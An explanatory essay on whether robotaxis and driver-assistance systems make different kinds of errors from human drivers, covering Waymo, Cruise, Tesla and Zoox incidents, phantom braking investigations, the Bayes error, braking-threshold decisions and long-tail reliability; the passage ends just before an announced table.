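# Whether computer drivers err differently from human drivers, and why machine perception stays imperfect

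## The claim and what would count as a different kind of error

An automated driving system (ADS), or computer driver, is hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, with no human watching the road. Robotaxis from Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, are the best-known example. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, by contrast controls steering and speed while a human supervises at all times. A crash under driver assistance can therefore involve a failure by the machine, the person supervising it, or both.

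Every ADS has an operating domain, the places, road types, speeds and weather in which its makers designed it to drive. A robotaxi company maps a service area, gets permission to operate there and keeps its cars inside it, as Mynet's *Robot Taksiler Nerelerde Yaygın?* (2026), a guide from a Turkish finance portal, explains. Some companies leave out freeways or awkward left turns at first. Rain and flooding give these cars trouble, and Waymo and Tesla have so far concentrated on the American sunbelt, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026). When a car gets stuck, it can request remote assistance from a person elsewhere, who gives the car guidance but does not steer it.

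Computer drivers do not drink, doze or look at their phones, but they have driven into floodwater, past stopped school buses and onto closed freeways. For about a decade, people have argued over whether such errors differ in kind from human ones or are ordinary driving errors that get more attention because no human was driving.

### The claim

Slate's *The Trollable Self-Driving Car*, a March 2016 essay by a researcher in Harvard's Vision Sciences Lab, is an early and blunt version of the claim. The essay granted that computer drivers might make fewer errors than people, but predicted that they would be "errors a human would never make", such as mistaking a garbage bag for a running pedestrian or a cloud for a truck. Researchers could already trick the best image-recognition software into labelling an orange as an ostrich, and the author saw no reason why cars would be exempt. The essay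 also said that computer drivers lacked the social skill of constantly guessing what other people on the road intend.

The garbage bag and the cloud were openly invented examples. The one real crash in the essay fits its thesis badly, because the software and a human made the same mistake. In February 2016 a Google self-driving car in Mountain View, California, moved back into its lane at 2 mph and hit a municipal bus, because the software had predicted that the bus would give way. Google's test driver had been watching the bus in the mirror and had expected the same thing.

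In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineer who joined the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) as senior safety adviser after late 2021, draws on actual incidents to argue that automation moves human error rather than removing it. She objects to the popular figure that drivers cause 94% of crashes because a driver's mistake comes at the end of a chain of events. A programmer's mistake comes at the start and has no effect until a particular situation triggers it. She adds that nobody can list those situations in advance, since no training set covers everything that can happen on a road. Her main example is phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no hazard that a person can see, and she connects it with a higher rate of rear-end collisions.

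Her evidence includes the 758 complaints about phantom braking that NHTSA had received by May 2022. These concerned Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, which their owners drove with driver assistance. The complaints show that camera-based software can brake when nothing is in the way, but they are weaker evidence about an ADS with other sensors and a restricted operating domain.

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) makes the claim in its most general form, arguing that machine mistakes differ from human ones in their "weirdness" rather than their frequency or severity. Human mistakes occur at the edge of what a person knows, cluster by topic, increase with fatigue and distraction, and often come with an admission of ignorance. Large language models, the software behind chatbots, can err on any question and state the wrong answer with full confidence.

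Schneier and Sanders were writing about chatbots, and only part of their contrast between human and machine errors applies to cars. The point about fatigue does, but the point about scattered errors does not seem to, because the known failures of robotaxis cluster heavily. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists repeated trouble with school buses, flooded streets and construction zones. Schneier and Sanders also concede that some of chatbots' odd behavior is more human than it looks. For example, rewording a question changes a chatbot's answer, but it also changes people's answers in opinion polls.

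### The case that the errors are mostly familiar

The opposing view is that computer drivers would have fewer crashes, of the same kinds that human drivers have, and that many of these would be caused by somebody else. Much of the harm on the roads comes from people who are drunk, tired, distracted or in a hurry, and a computer driver is none of these. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, on Schneier on Security, quotes at length a New York Times op-ed in which a neurosurgeon makes the moral case for driverless cars. The surgeon writes that more than 39,000 Americans died in motor vehicle crashes in a year, and that doctors stop a medical trial early when the benefit is so large that withholding the treatment would be unethical. The surgeon calls driverless cars a "public health breakthrough".

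Waymo's safety page reports that its cars have 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, and 82% fewer causing any injury, than human drivers over the same distance in the same cities. These are Waymo's own figures, but a research body outside the company, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found a lower crash rate. In July 2026, it found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough for a police report was 68% below that of human drivers, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026). The 68% and 82% figures do not contradict each other, because they cover different sets of crashes.

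Waymo's breakdown by crash type also supports the opposing view. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected at human rates, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected. Front-to-rear injury crashes showed the smallest percentage reduction, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and are now the largest group. No listed type of injury crash was more common than expected, and front-to-rear crashes are already very familiar among human drivers.

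But an unusual error can cause a crash that looks familiar. If a car brakes for a shadow and the driver behind runs into it, the police report describes an ordinary rear-end collision. To tell whether the error that caused it was also ordinary, we have to look at where in the driving task it arose.

### Where in the driving task an error can arise

Engineers commonly split driving into five steps: sense, perceive, predict, plan and act.

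Sensing is the intake of raw signals. A person fails at it by looking at a phone while the light changes, and a machine fails when its sensors deliver a poor signal. Cummings suspects that low sun explains why a car may behave differently on the same stretch of road at different hours, though low sun makes people squint too. Waymo addresses the problem by using several kinds of sensor. The first lesson that Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai gives in the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) is that cameras alone are not enough. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, maps the surroundings in three dimensions, and radar measures speed and keeps working when visibility drops.

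Perception turns those signals into an account of what is on the road, where it is and how it moves. A person may see a motorcycle and judge it to be farther away than it is. A machine made a different kind of error in March 2023, when a robotaxi from Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise's account, as Cummings reports it, the software had inferred the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected the lidar data that placed it correctly. The error was in how the software interpreted the data, and it is hard to imagine a person making it while staring at the back of a bus.

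A prediction error is a mistake about what other road users will do next. The Google test driver who expected the bus to yield made one. So did a computer driver in June 2022, when a Cruise car turning left across traffic predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn, although the Prius could not have turned at that speed. The Cruise car stopped in the middle of the intersection and the Prius hit it, injuring people in both cars.

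Planning is the choice of a path and a speed. People make planning errors when they overtake without enough room. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles in the spring of 2026 because the software might let a car "slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads, according to the recall report quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. The slowing suggests that the software had detected something ahead and that the error was in the decision to continue, though a recall notice is weak evidence of the cause.

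Acting means carrying out the plan with the wheel and pedals. A person can err at this step by pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. The equivalent machine error would be a brake that delivers less force than the software commanded, which is an ordinary mechanical fault. Phantom braking becomes visible at this step, but the brakes are working correctly and the error occurred at an earlier step.

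The steps are a way of sorting errors and need not match separate parts of the software. In an end-to-end design, one neural network goes straight from sensor data to steering and braking, which makes it harder to tell where an error arose. According to Virgilio's *Esistono scorciatoie AI per la guida autonoma?*, Waymo uses an independent layer to check each proposed path against physics, traffic rules and the risk of collision before the car follows it, so it does not rely on such a network alone.

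### Three meanings of "different"

People who say that computer drivers err differently can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One sense of "different" is a different crash mix, meaning the share of each crash type among all crashes. Researchers can measure it fairly directly from crash records. It is also the weakest sense, because the mix changes whenever one type of crash becomes rarer and the others don't. Suppose that over some distance human drivers have 100 crashes, 90 from drink or inattention and 10 from unusual situations. A computer driver that cuts the 90 to 9 and leaves the 10 unchanged has 19 crashes. More than half of those come from unusual situations, even though the computer driver is no worse than people at avoiding either kind of crash.

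A stronger meaning is that the errors have different triggers, with the machine failing in situations that most people handle. If the computer driver in the example instead had 5 crashes from inattention-like lapses and 15 from unusual situations, its 20 crashes to people's 100 would make it 80% safer overall, but in unusual situations it would crash 50% more often than people. A driver can therefore be safer overall and still err differently, so a low crash rate cannot settle the question. A video of a robotaxi in floodwater does not establish a different trigger either, since people drive into floodwater every year. Showing a difference would require knowing how often each kind of driver errs per flooded road it meets, which crash statistics do not contain. Crash statistics may also omit the error itself. Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame,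 California, on November 5, 2026, but there was no collision and nobody was hurt, so a table of injury crashes would not include the incident.

Those three cars also illustrate the remaining meaning, a difference in how errors are correlated. Cars that run the same software can fail in the same way at the same time. Cummings describes a driver who found his car trapped among 20 Cruise vehicles that had all lost their connection to the remote operations centre. Human errors are correlated too, through fog, holiday weekends or a badly signed ramp, but their common cause is mostly outside the driver, whereas in a fleet it can be the software that drives the cars. Average crashes per mile don't show this correlation, because twenty crashes spread over a year give the same rate as twenty on one morning after a bad software update.

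Sharing the software should also help, because one repair reaches every car, though the benefit depends on how good the repair is. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. The DMV had by then already restricted the company once.

### Computer drivers on the road in late 2026

Waymo is far ahead. It operated in 15 US cities in mid-November, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). On the same day, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reported 13 operating areas, probably because one area can include several cities. The company gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week and had passed 20 million in total by October, according to *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing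 in Madrid next year* (CNA, 2026). Its cars are off the freeways for now because the California DMV barred them from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo then suspended freeway driving elsewhere.

The newest mileage figure comes from Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said in late October that Waymo had passed 300 million autonomous miles, as 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026) reported. In May the Los Angeles Times had given 170 million. Waymo's safety page has a more useful figure for comparisons with people, 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Of these, 92.1 million were in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger,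 according to the regulator's data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). That matters for injury counts because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt, while a human driver's car always has at least one person.

Tesla carries robotaxi passengers only in Texas and Florida. Its registered automated fleet in Texas grew from 42 vehicles in May to more than 1,500 in November, according to Texas Public Radio. In early December the company claimed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total includes miles with a human supervisor. If it does, part of it is not ADS driving. The Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026) reported that Amazon's Zoox, which builds cars without a steering wheel, has carried over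 a million riders in San Francisco and Las Vegas. It also reported that Zoox began rides in Santa Monica in November for employees and their friends and families.

Outside the United States, Baidu's Apollo Go, Pony.ai and WeRide run driverless rides in parts of Wuhan, Beijing, Guangzhou and Shenzhen, according to Mynet. WeRide also runs them with Uber in Abu Dhabi. Pony.ai and WeRide each had more than a thousand vehicles by early 2026. For American roads, though, the public record of how computer drivers err mostly covers one company's software on surface streets in five metropolitan areas.

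## Theory: how perception differs from tasks with clear answers

Machines now score close to 100% on some very hard tasks, but computer drivers still brake for shadows. Driving differs from those tasks in whether the full state is visible, whether the rules are fixed, whether somebody can check an answer, and whether there is time to try again.

Chess is favourable on all four. The program receives the exact position, with no piece hidden behind another. The rules never change, anyone can verify a checkmate, and the program can try millions of continuations and discard the bad ones before it moves. Mathematics is nearly as favourable, since a problem's statement usually contains everything relevant to the answer, and a solver who finds a mistake can start again. In "GPT-6 Astra" (September 2026), OpenAI reports that its model of that name scored about 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest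 part of a problem set from the research organisation Epoch AI.

Even in mathematics, Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath had to address errors in 42% of all problems. A task can have clear answers even if its answer key is wrong at first, as long as a mathematician who doubts the key can redo the derivation and show others where it went wrong.

Driving differs from tasks with clear answers in several ways. Important information can be hidden, as when a parked van blocks the view of a child. The traffic code may be fixed, but other people break it, and it can't list everything that might fall off a truck. Answers are also harder to check, because the correct label for a camera image is often just the opinion of a person who looked at the recording. Finally, a second attempt takes time, and a car at 65 mph travels 29 metres every second.

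These are differences of degree. Software beats professionals at poker even though it can't see their cards, but those cards come from a known deck of 52. Nothing comparable limits what may be behind the van. Some perception tasks are also close to solved. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, cite an error rate of 0.21% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A street scene is much more ambiguous than a digit in the middle of a clean square, for reasons that start with the geometry of a camera.

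### Why an image does not settle the scene

A camera projects a three-dimensional scene onto a flat sensor. An object of height H at distance Z produces an image of height h = f × H / Z, where f is the focal length of the lens. Engineers know f and can measure h from the image, but that leaves one equation with two unknowns, H and Z. A child 0.9 metres tall at 10 metres therefore produces an image of the same height as an adult of 1.8 metres at 20 metres. At 30 mph, hard braking on a dry road takes roughly 13 metres, so the car can stop before reaching the adult but not the child.

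People get around this by using familiar sizes and by noticing where the feet meet the road. Software learns similar regularities from data, but they can fail, as they did with the articulated bus that the Cruise robotaxi hit.

Occlusion is a harder limit, because an image contains no direct information about what is hidden behind a van, for example. A pedestrian's reflection in a shop window can send the lens much the same light as a pedestrian actually standing there. Glare drives pixels to their maximum value, so many different scenes produce the same white patch. According to *Redefining “Safety” for Self-Driving Cars*, a late 2017 essay in Scientific American, a fatal crash in Florida under Tesla's Autopilot happened mainly because the sensors did not distinguish a large white truck from the bright sky behind it.

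Other sensors fill some of these gaps:

| Sensor | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Colour, lettering, traffic lights, brake lights, fine shape | Direct distance; detail in darkness and glare |
| Radar | Distance and closing speed, in darkness and most weather | Fine shape; often the difference between a stopped car and a metal sign or bridge near it |
| Lidar | Distance to many points, day or night, and so three-dimensional shape | The colour of a traffic light; much of its range in fog, heavy rain and spray |

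Combining sensors helps because their weaknesses only partly overlap. A shadow on the asphalt may look like an object on camera, but it produces no radar echo. A steel bridge over the road produces a strong echo, but the camera image shows the road continuing underneath. None of the three sensors reliably detects a child behind a van. When the sensors disagree, the software must also determine which one to rely on, and Cruise's software relied on the wrong one. The Scientific American essay, whose author builds self-driving cars, adds that cost and computing power limit how many sensors a car can carry and that nobody knows the ideal set.

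NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a camera-only driver-assistance system, performs in conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants. It lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla's responses to the inquiry revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these additional crashes, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and either did not recognize that its view had deteriorated or did not warn the driver in time. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update might have affected three of the nine listed crashes.

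A system that uses only cameras may be unable to avoid losing sight of a car in glare. Failing to detect that the image has deteriorated is a separate fault, and probably easier to fix, because a washed-out image differs measurably from a normal one. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more thorough stage of investigation that can lead to a recall.

### The lowest possible error

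Suppose a camera produces the same grey blob on many occasions, and the blob is a pedestrian 70% of the time and a signpost the other 30%. The software cannot tell the two apart because the input is identical. Its best policy is to answer "pedestrian" every time, which will be wrong 30% of the time no matter how much more it trains on the same images.

Statisticians call the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs the Bayes error. In symbols,

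R* = 1 − E[max P(y|x)]

Here x is the input, y is the true category, and P(y|x) is the probability of that category given the input. The maximum picks out the most likely category, and E is the average over all inputs the system receives. With only two categories, R* is the average probability of the less likely one, the form Ishida and colleagues use. R* is zero if the two categories never produce the same input.

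The average error rate can be low even when the error rate on some inputs is high. If one input in a hundred is a blob of this sort and the other 99 are unmistakable, R* is only 0.3%. A system that reaches this minimum scores 99.7% on a test but still gets 30% of the blobs wrong.

Another sensor can reduce the lowest possible error rate. Suppose lidar measures 63 of the 70 pedestrians and 3 of the 30 signposts as being as wide as a body. The software now answers "pedestrian" for those 66 cases, and is wrong about 3, and "signpost" for the other 34, and is wrong about 7. The lowest possible error rate falls from 30% to 10%. Extra input can never raise this rate, because the best possible software could always ignore it. Real software can still make more errors with an extra sensor if it relies on the wrong one.

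More frames help only if they contain new information. Suppose that each new frame is three times as likely to occur with a pedestrian as with a signpost. Two more frames then raise the odds on a pedestrian from 7:3 to 21:1, if their errors are independent. If the same glare spoils all the frames, the odds barely change. Motion is more useful than repetition. As the car advances, near objects shift across the image faster than distant ones, which reveals their distance, and a pedestrian's legs swing while a signpost stays still. But observing motion takes time, and at 30 mph the car travels almost 7 metres in half a second.

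R* is a floor only for a given set of inputs. It doesn't limit driving as a whole, because a car can carry better sensors, slow down or move to get a clearer view.

The lowest error rate any classifier could reach is also hard to measure. Ishida and colleagues proposed estimating it from disagreement among people. If 45 of 50 labellers choose one of two categories for an image and 5 choose the other, the image counts as 0.1, and the estimate is the average over all the images. Their results suggested that the best networks had reached this floor, or soon would, on some benchmarks, including CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

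Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, found that this estimate was higher than the test error of an existing network, the Vision Transformer, even though it was meant to be the lowest error any classifier could achieve. They traced the discrepancy to the labelling. The original CIFAR-10 labels came in effect from the full-size photographs, whereas the people whose disagreement supplied the estimate had seen only versions shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Having only about 50 labellers per image cannot explain the discrepancy, because Ushio and colleagues proved that a small number of labellers pushes the estimate down, in this case by less than 0.3 percentage points.

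This matters for cars because disagreement between people doesn't prove that a scene is ambiguous. They may disagree because of what they were shown or because of the limits of human eyesight, and software with the full sensor data might do better.

### When to brake

A self-driving car doesn't need to identify the blob to decide whether to brake for it. The two possible errors in that decision have very different consequences. A miss, a failure to respond to a real hazard, can kill somebody. A false alarm, a response to a hazard that isn't there, usually causes a jolt and some risk of being hit by the car behind.

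Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, C_miss the cost of a miss and C_false the cost of braking for nothing, and treat correct decisions as free. Braking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and driving on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Braking is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss is greater than (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

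If failing to brake for a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever the chance of a pedestrian is above 1%. A car that follows this rule will brake when the chance is 2% and, by design, 98 out of 100 such stops will be unnecessary.

The threshold should vary with the situation. A truck close behind makes a false alarm more dangerous, and a higher speed makes both false alarms and missed hazards more dangerous. The formula also leaves out how hard the car brakes. VERN, a Dutch association of professional drivers and transport businesses, complains that automatic emergency braking often applies maximum force where an experienced driver would brake gently, according to Infostart's *Fantomfékezés, avagy amikor túl jó egy autó biztonsági rendszere* (2026). This criticism fits the theory, because gentle braking makes a false alarm less dangerous and gives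 the system time to process more frames. VERN's advice to switch the systems off temporarily in crowded, chaotic traffic is less convincing, because real hazards are also more common there.

The rule depends on a good estimate of p. Engineers often check that a system is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 1% chance happen 1% of the time. Ushio and colleagues point out that a constant guess can pass this check. If hazards are present in 1 of 10,000 moments, software that reports a probability of 0.01% at every moment is perfectly calibrated but would never brake for a hazard.

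Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Only better inputs or better models can reduce both. Carmakers objected that a stricter US standard for automatic emergency braking, which stops a car when a collision looks imminent, would produce more false alarms (Boigon, *Automakers say new automatic emergency braking standard will cause more false positives*, 2024). They have an interest in a looser standard, and their argument holds only as long as the technology stays the same.

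Automatic emergency braking has so far improved more slowly than the regulator hoped. The standard requires the systems to activate at up to 90 mph and to avoid vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests. In November 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. In preliminary tests, 2025 models had struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false-positive braking in the same notice. Changing the threshold alone cannot fix both the failures to avoid contact and the false braking.

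### Why most alarms can be false

Hazards that demand hard braking are rare, so even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a hazard is present in 1 of every 10,000 moments, and a detector catches 99.9% of hazards and gives a false alarm in only 0.1% of the moments without one. About 10 of every 11 alarms would be false.

In 10 million moments with 1,000 hazards, a detector that is right 99.9% of the time catches 999 of the hazards. It also raises an alarm in 0.1% of the 9,999,000 safe moments, which makes 9,999 false alarms. About 10 in 11 of its 10,998 alarms are therefore false, because safe moments are so much more common than hazards. For only one alarm in ten to be false, the false-alarm rate would have to fall about ninetyfold, to roughly 0.001%.

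The numbers are only illustrative. A car that worked like this and made ten decisions a second would brake for no reason about every 100 seconds, which would make it impossible to sell. Real systems have to do far better, and one way is to require that an object persist over several frames before the car brakes. This removes random flickers but does little about shadows, which persist from frame to frame as pedestrians do.

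Together with the braking rule, this result suggests one way phantom braking could arise. After an alarm from the detector in the example, the chance of a real hazard is about 1 in 11. Braking is still the better choice if a miss is more than ten times as bad as a false alarm, and most people would put the ratio much higher. A car following the best available policy can therefore brake for nothing after ten of every eleven alarms. Field evidence is needed to determine whether actual cases arise this way or from plain software faults.

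### Phantom braking on the road

Most of the triggers that drivers describe are ones we would expect from the ambiguity of images. Infostart lists shadows on the road and the edges of tunnel and overpass entrances. Truck drivers told US regulators about overpass shadows and guardrails on curves, according to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected*. On a curve, a guardrail is straight ahead of the truck and is harmless only because the road bends.

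Regulators have more reports of unexpected braking for Tesla than for any other carmaker. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed a four-year investigation of 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. The braking occurred under cruise control or driver assistance and was separate from the cars' emergency braking. Owners typically said their cars lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in the lane. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. After removing duplicates, NHTSA had about 25,900 reports, or roughly one for every 27 cars.

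NHTSA identified no collisions among the complaints. Drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither came to a complete stop nor left their lanes. The agency closed the case because of the "low demonstrated hazard", but said this did not mean it had found that no defect exists. The number of complaints is a poor measure of how often the cars braked, because it rose when a recall or the investigation was in the news.

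False alarms from emergency braking seem to have done more harm. By April 2024, NHTSA had 1,294 complaints about Honda's CR-V and Accord, and across all its sources it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), which covers another 295,125 Hondas (Insight and Passport models), lists 475 reports, three of which alleged a crash. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) describes a similar investigation of the Volkswagen Atlas, covering 101,066 cars and 187 reports.

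Heavy trucks are a particular concern. NHTSA opened a deeper investigation of about 250,000 Daimler trucks whose software may misidentify an object and stop the vehicle (*Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*, 2025). Investigators had reviewed reports on 347 vehicles, including 24 crashes, 13 injuries and one death, according to The Brake Report's *NHTSA Expands Probe into Daimler Trucks Automatic Emergency Braking Errors*. Land Line reports that some of the trucks stopped completely in a travel lane, which leaves the driver behind much less room for error than a brief loss of 10 or 20 mph. These counts do not prove that false braking caused any given crash, and the investigations began because the complaints left that question open.

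All of these vehicles had human drivers. The clearest case involving an ADS is Zoox. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concluded that hard braking by the company's vehicles contributed to four collisions, three of which caused injuries. According to Claims Journal (2025), all four involved a vulnerable road user, the regulator's term for people such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and in two of them a motorcyclist hit a Zoox vehicle from behind.

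The Zoox problem differs from braking for a shadow, though the result was the same for the motorcyclist behind. One trigger was a real cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk. Zoox told NHTSA that its software might have "incorrectly anticipated a collision" or reacted too cautiously. By that description, the error was in prediction or planning rather than perception, so better sensors would not necessarily have prevented it.

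It is unclear how much phantom braking adds to crashes across the industry. Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum that self-driving cars appeared to have about twice the human rate of rear-end collisions. That figure is a poor guide to Waymo's current fleet, because the company reports a lower rate of front-to-rear injury crashes than human drivers have. However, the two figures cover different years and kinds of crash.

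Automatic braking can also limit the damage from another car's false alarm. Infostart describes a car that braked to a standstill for no reason near a motorway tunnel in Europe, presumably a case of phantom braking. A newly licensed driver was following at a normal distance, and the emergency braking in the following driver's car prevented a collision.

### Which errors better software can remove

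Some errors come from inputs that fit more than one scene, and software cannot remove them without new inputs. Others come from a model that misuses good data or from gaps in the training data, including the long tail of situations that are each rare but together common. The Cruise bus crash was a removable error, since the lidar had located the bus correctly. Giving the same recording to a better program or a person can help tell the two kinds apart. If either interprets it correctly without knowing the outcome, the recording contained enough information. When both fail, the scene may be ambiguous, or they may have overlooked something.

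Phantom braking often looks removable by this standard, since Honda and Zoox both addressed it without new sensors. In 2024, Honda maintained that some customers might have misunderstood the system's limits, and many owners told NHTSA that dealers had described the braking as normal. American Honda's *Product Update* (July 2026) attributed unexpected deceleration in 2018–20 Accords and 2017–19 CR-Vs to "software programming issues" and offered an update. Zoox also changed its software, and NHTSA accepted the company's data showing that the hard-braking incidents had been resolved.

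But an update can stop false alarms either by improving the estimate of p or by raising the threshold, and a higher threshold makes the car brake less often for both shadows and pedestrians. The published accounts of these repairs do not include how many real hazards the cars missed before and after, so fewer false alarms are weak evidence that perception improved.

The Tesla record has a similar gap. NHTSA received 45 reports of incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026, after Tesla released two updates aimed at the problem in early 2022. Better software may explain most of the decline, but fading publicity may explain some of it. Part of the earlier pattern in complaints and field data also matched Tesla's move from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Removing radar can raise the lowest achievable error rate but cannot reduce it. Switching to new and less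 mature software would produce the same pattern, so the timing does not show whether the cause was the loss of radar or the new software.

Some errors also have nothing to do with what the sensors pick up. A person pushing a bicycle, like the woman an Uber test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, could count as a pedestrian or a cyclist. A sharper image does not help, because the uncertainty is about the words. If half the labellers choose each category, the formula gives a 50% error for that image, even though everyone agrees on what is on the road. Ishida and colleagues also applied their method to whether papers were accepted at a machine-learning conference, where the "true" category is likewise a human decision.

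So R* mixes uncertainty about the world with vagueness in the categories, and only the uncertainty is dangerous in itself. Engineers can avoid much of the vagueness by choosing broader categories, such as "vulnerable road user", or by having the software estimate size, position and speed directly. Distinguishing cyclists from pedestrians still has some use, because a cyclist can cover several times as much ground in two seconds, and someone walking a bicycle can get on it.

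### Safe action instead of perfect labels

In many cases, perfect labels are the wrong standard, because a car needs only to act safely and can do that without them. For example, if the blob is a pedestrian 70% of the time, and a miss does 100 units of harm while a false alarm does 1, the expected harm is 0.3 from braking and 70 from driving on. The car should clearly brake, even though the best label is wrong 30% of the time.

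Caution can even make up for missing information. In March 2017, a driver in Tempe turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic, two of which were full of stationary cars, and hit an Uber that was driving itself at 38 mph in the third. Neither driver could clearly see the other's path. The essay in Scientific American argues that a person in the Uber's place might have noticed the blocked view and slowed down. They would only have needed to recognise that there was room for a hidden car.

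The reply is weaker where no action is safe under every interpretation. Treating every dark patch as an obstacle is unsafe because it causes phantom braking. Stopping for a real obstacle can also be unsafe. In November 2017, a self-driving shuttle in Las Vegas detected a delivery truck backing up, then stopped and waited. The truck driver had not seen the shuttle and kept reversing until the truck grazed the shuttle's bumper. The shuttle's perception had worked, but it neither honked nor backed away.

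Judging a system by its actions also changes which cases count as hard. Suppose a dark patch under an overpass is 99% certain to be a shadow. With the same costs of 100 and 1, braking has an expected cost of 0.99 and driving on has an expected cost of 1, so a small error in p can change the decision. Deciding whether to brake is harder here than for a figure in the lane who is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a cyclist, because the car should brake for either one.

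## Theory: rare situations and the reliability that driving demands

A driver who handles one dark patch correctly still has millions of other decisions to make, and one bad decision can kill somebody. Alyssa Vance, in *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), argued that this is the main reason self-driving cars had progressed more slowly than software for language and images. Researchers usually score a model on the average case, so a program that reads 999 of 1,000 handwritten digits correctly counts as excellent, whichever digit it gets wrong. A self-driving car has to match people in the worst cases, and people very rarely make fatal mistakes.

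### The human standard

NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts deaths on US roads at 36,640, or 1.10 per 100 million miles driven, which is one death every 91 million miles. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports a lower national rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. But the rate usually rises in the second half of the year, so the full-year figure is the better standard.

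Vance assumed that a driver makes 100 decisions per mile. At the 2025 death rate, that makes about 9 billion decisions per death, or roughly 99.99999999% reliability. (The post prints one more nine, apparently by mistake.) Vance puts the best accuracy on handwritten digits at about 99.9%. A model that reliable would make a wrong decision every ten miles, about nine million times the human rate of fatal decisions. Redwood Research, which was working on worst-case reliability, had reached about 99.997% with software that generates text. At that rate, a driver would still make a wrong decision about every 330 miles.

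The comparison is unfair because it sets all of the model's errors against only the fatal errors of people. As a commenter on Vance's post objected, a driver can correct most wrong decisions with the next one. If a crash took four wrong decisions in a row, and each decision had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, this would happen once in a trillion decisions, or once every 10 billion miles, which is far better than people manage. But real errors are not independent, because a shadow that the software misreads in one frame usually looks the same in the next. Safety therefore depends on how often an error lasts until it is too late to correct, which an accuracy score on separate images doesn't measure.

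Another objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers. About 30% of road deaths in 2024 involved an alcohol-impaired driver, according to National Safety Council data in Land Line's *Traffic fatalities fall, but some states buck the trend* (2026). Excluding that share of deaths would lower the 2025 rate from 1.10 to about 0.8. A sober driver is a stricter standard, but that change is tiny next to a gap of several orders of magnitude.

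Other commenters pointed out that the people who design roads and vehicles also deserve some of the credit for human reliability. Guardrails and wide lanes make common human mistakes less deadly. Engineers have had a century to design roads around those mistakes, but only a few years to do the same for software. If a machine makes different kinds of mistakes, it could make fewer than a person but get less protection from the road when it makes one.

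### How many rare situations there are

High reliability is hard to reach if the remaining errors come from a long tail of rare situations. Suppose there are 10,000 types of situation that a computer driver cannot handle, and it meets each type once in 100 million miles. It would then meet a situation it cannot handle every 10,000 miles. If engineers found and fixed 100 of the types, these encounters would fall by only 1%.

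The same number of surprises could be distributed very differently among types. In each row below, the car starts with one surprise every 10,000 miles, and engineers fix the 100 most common types.

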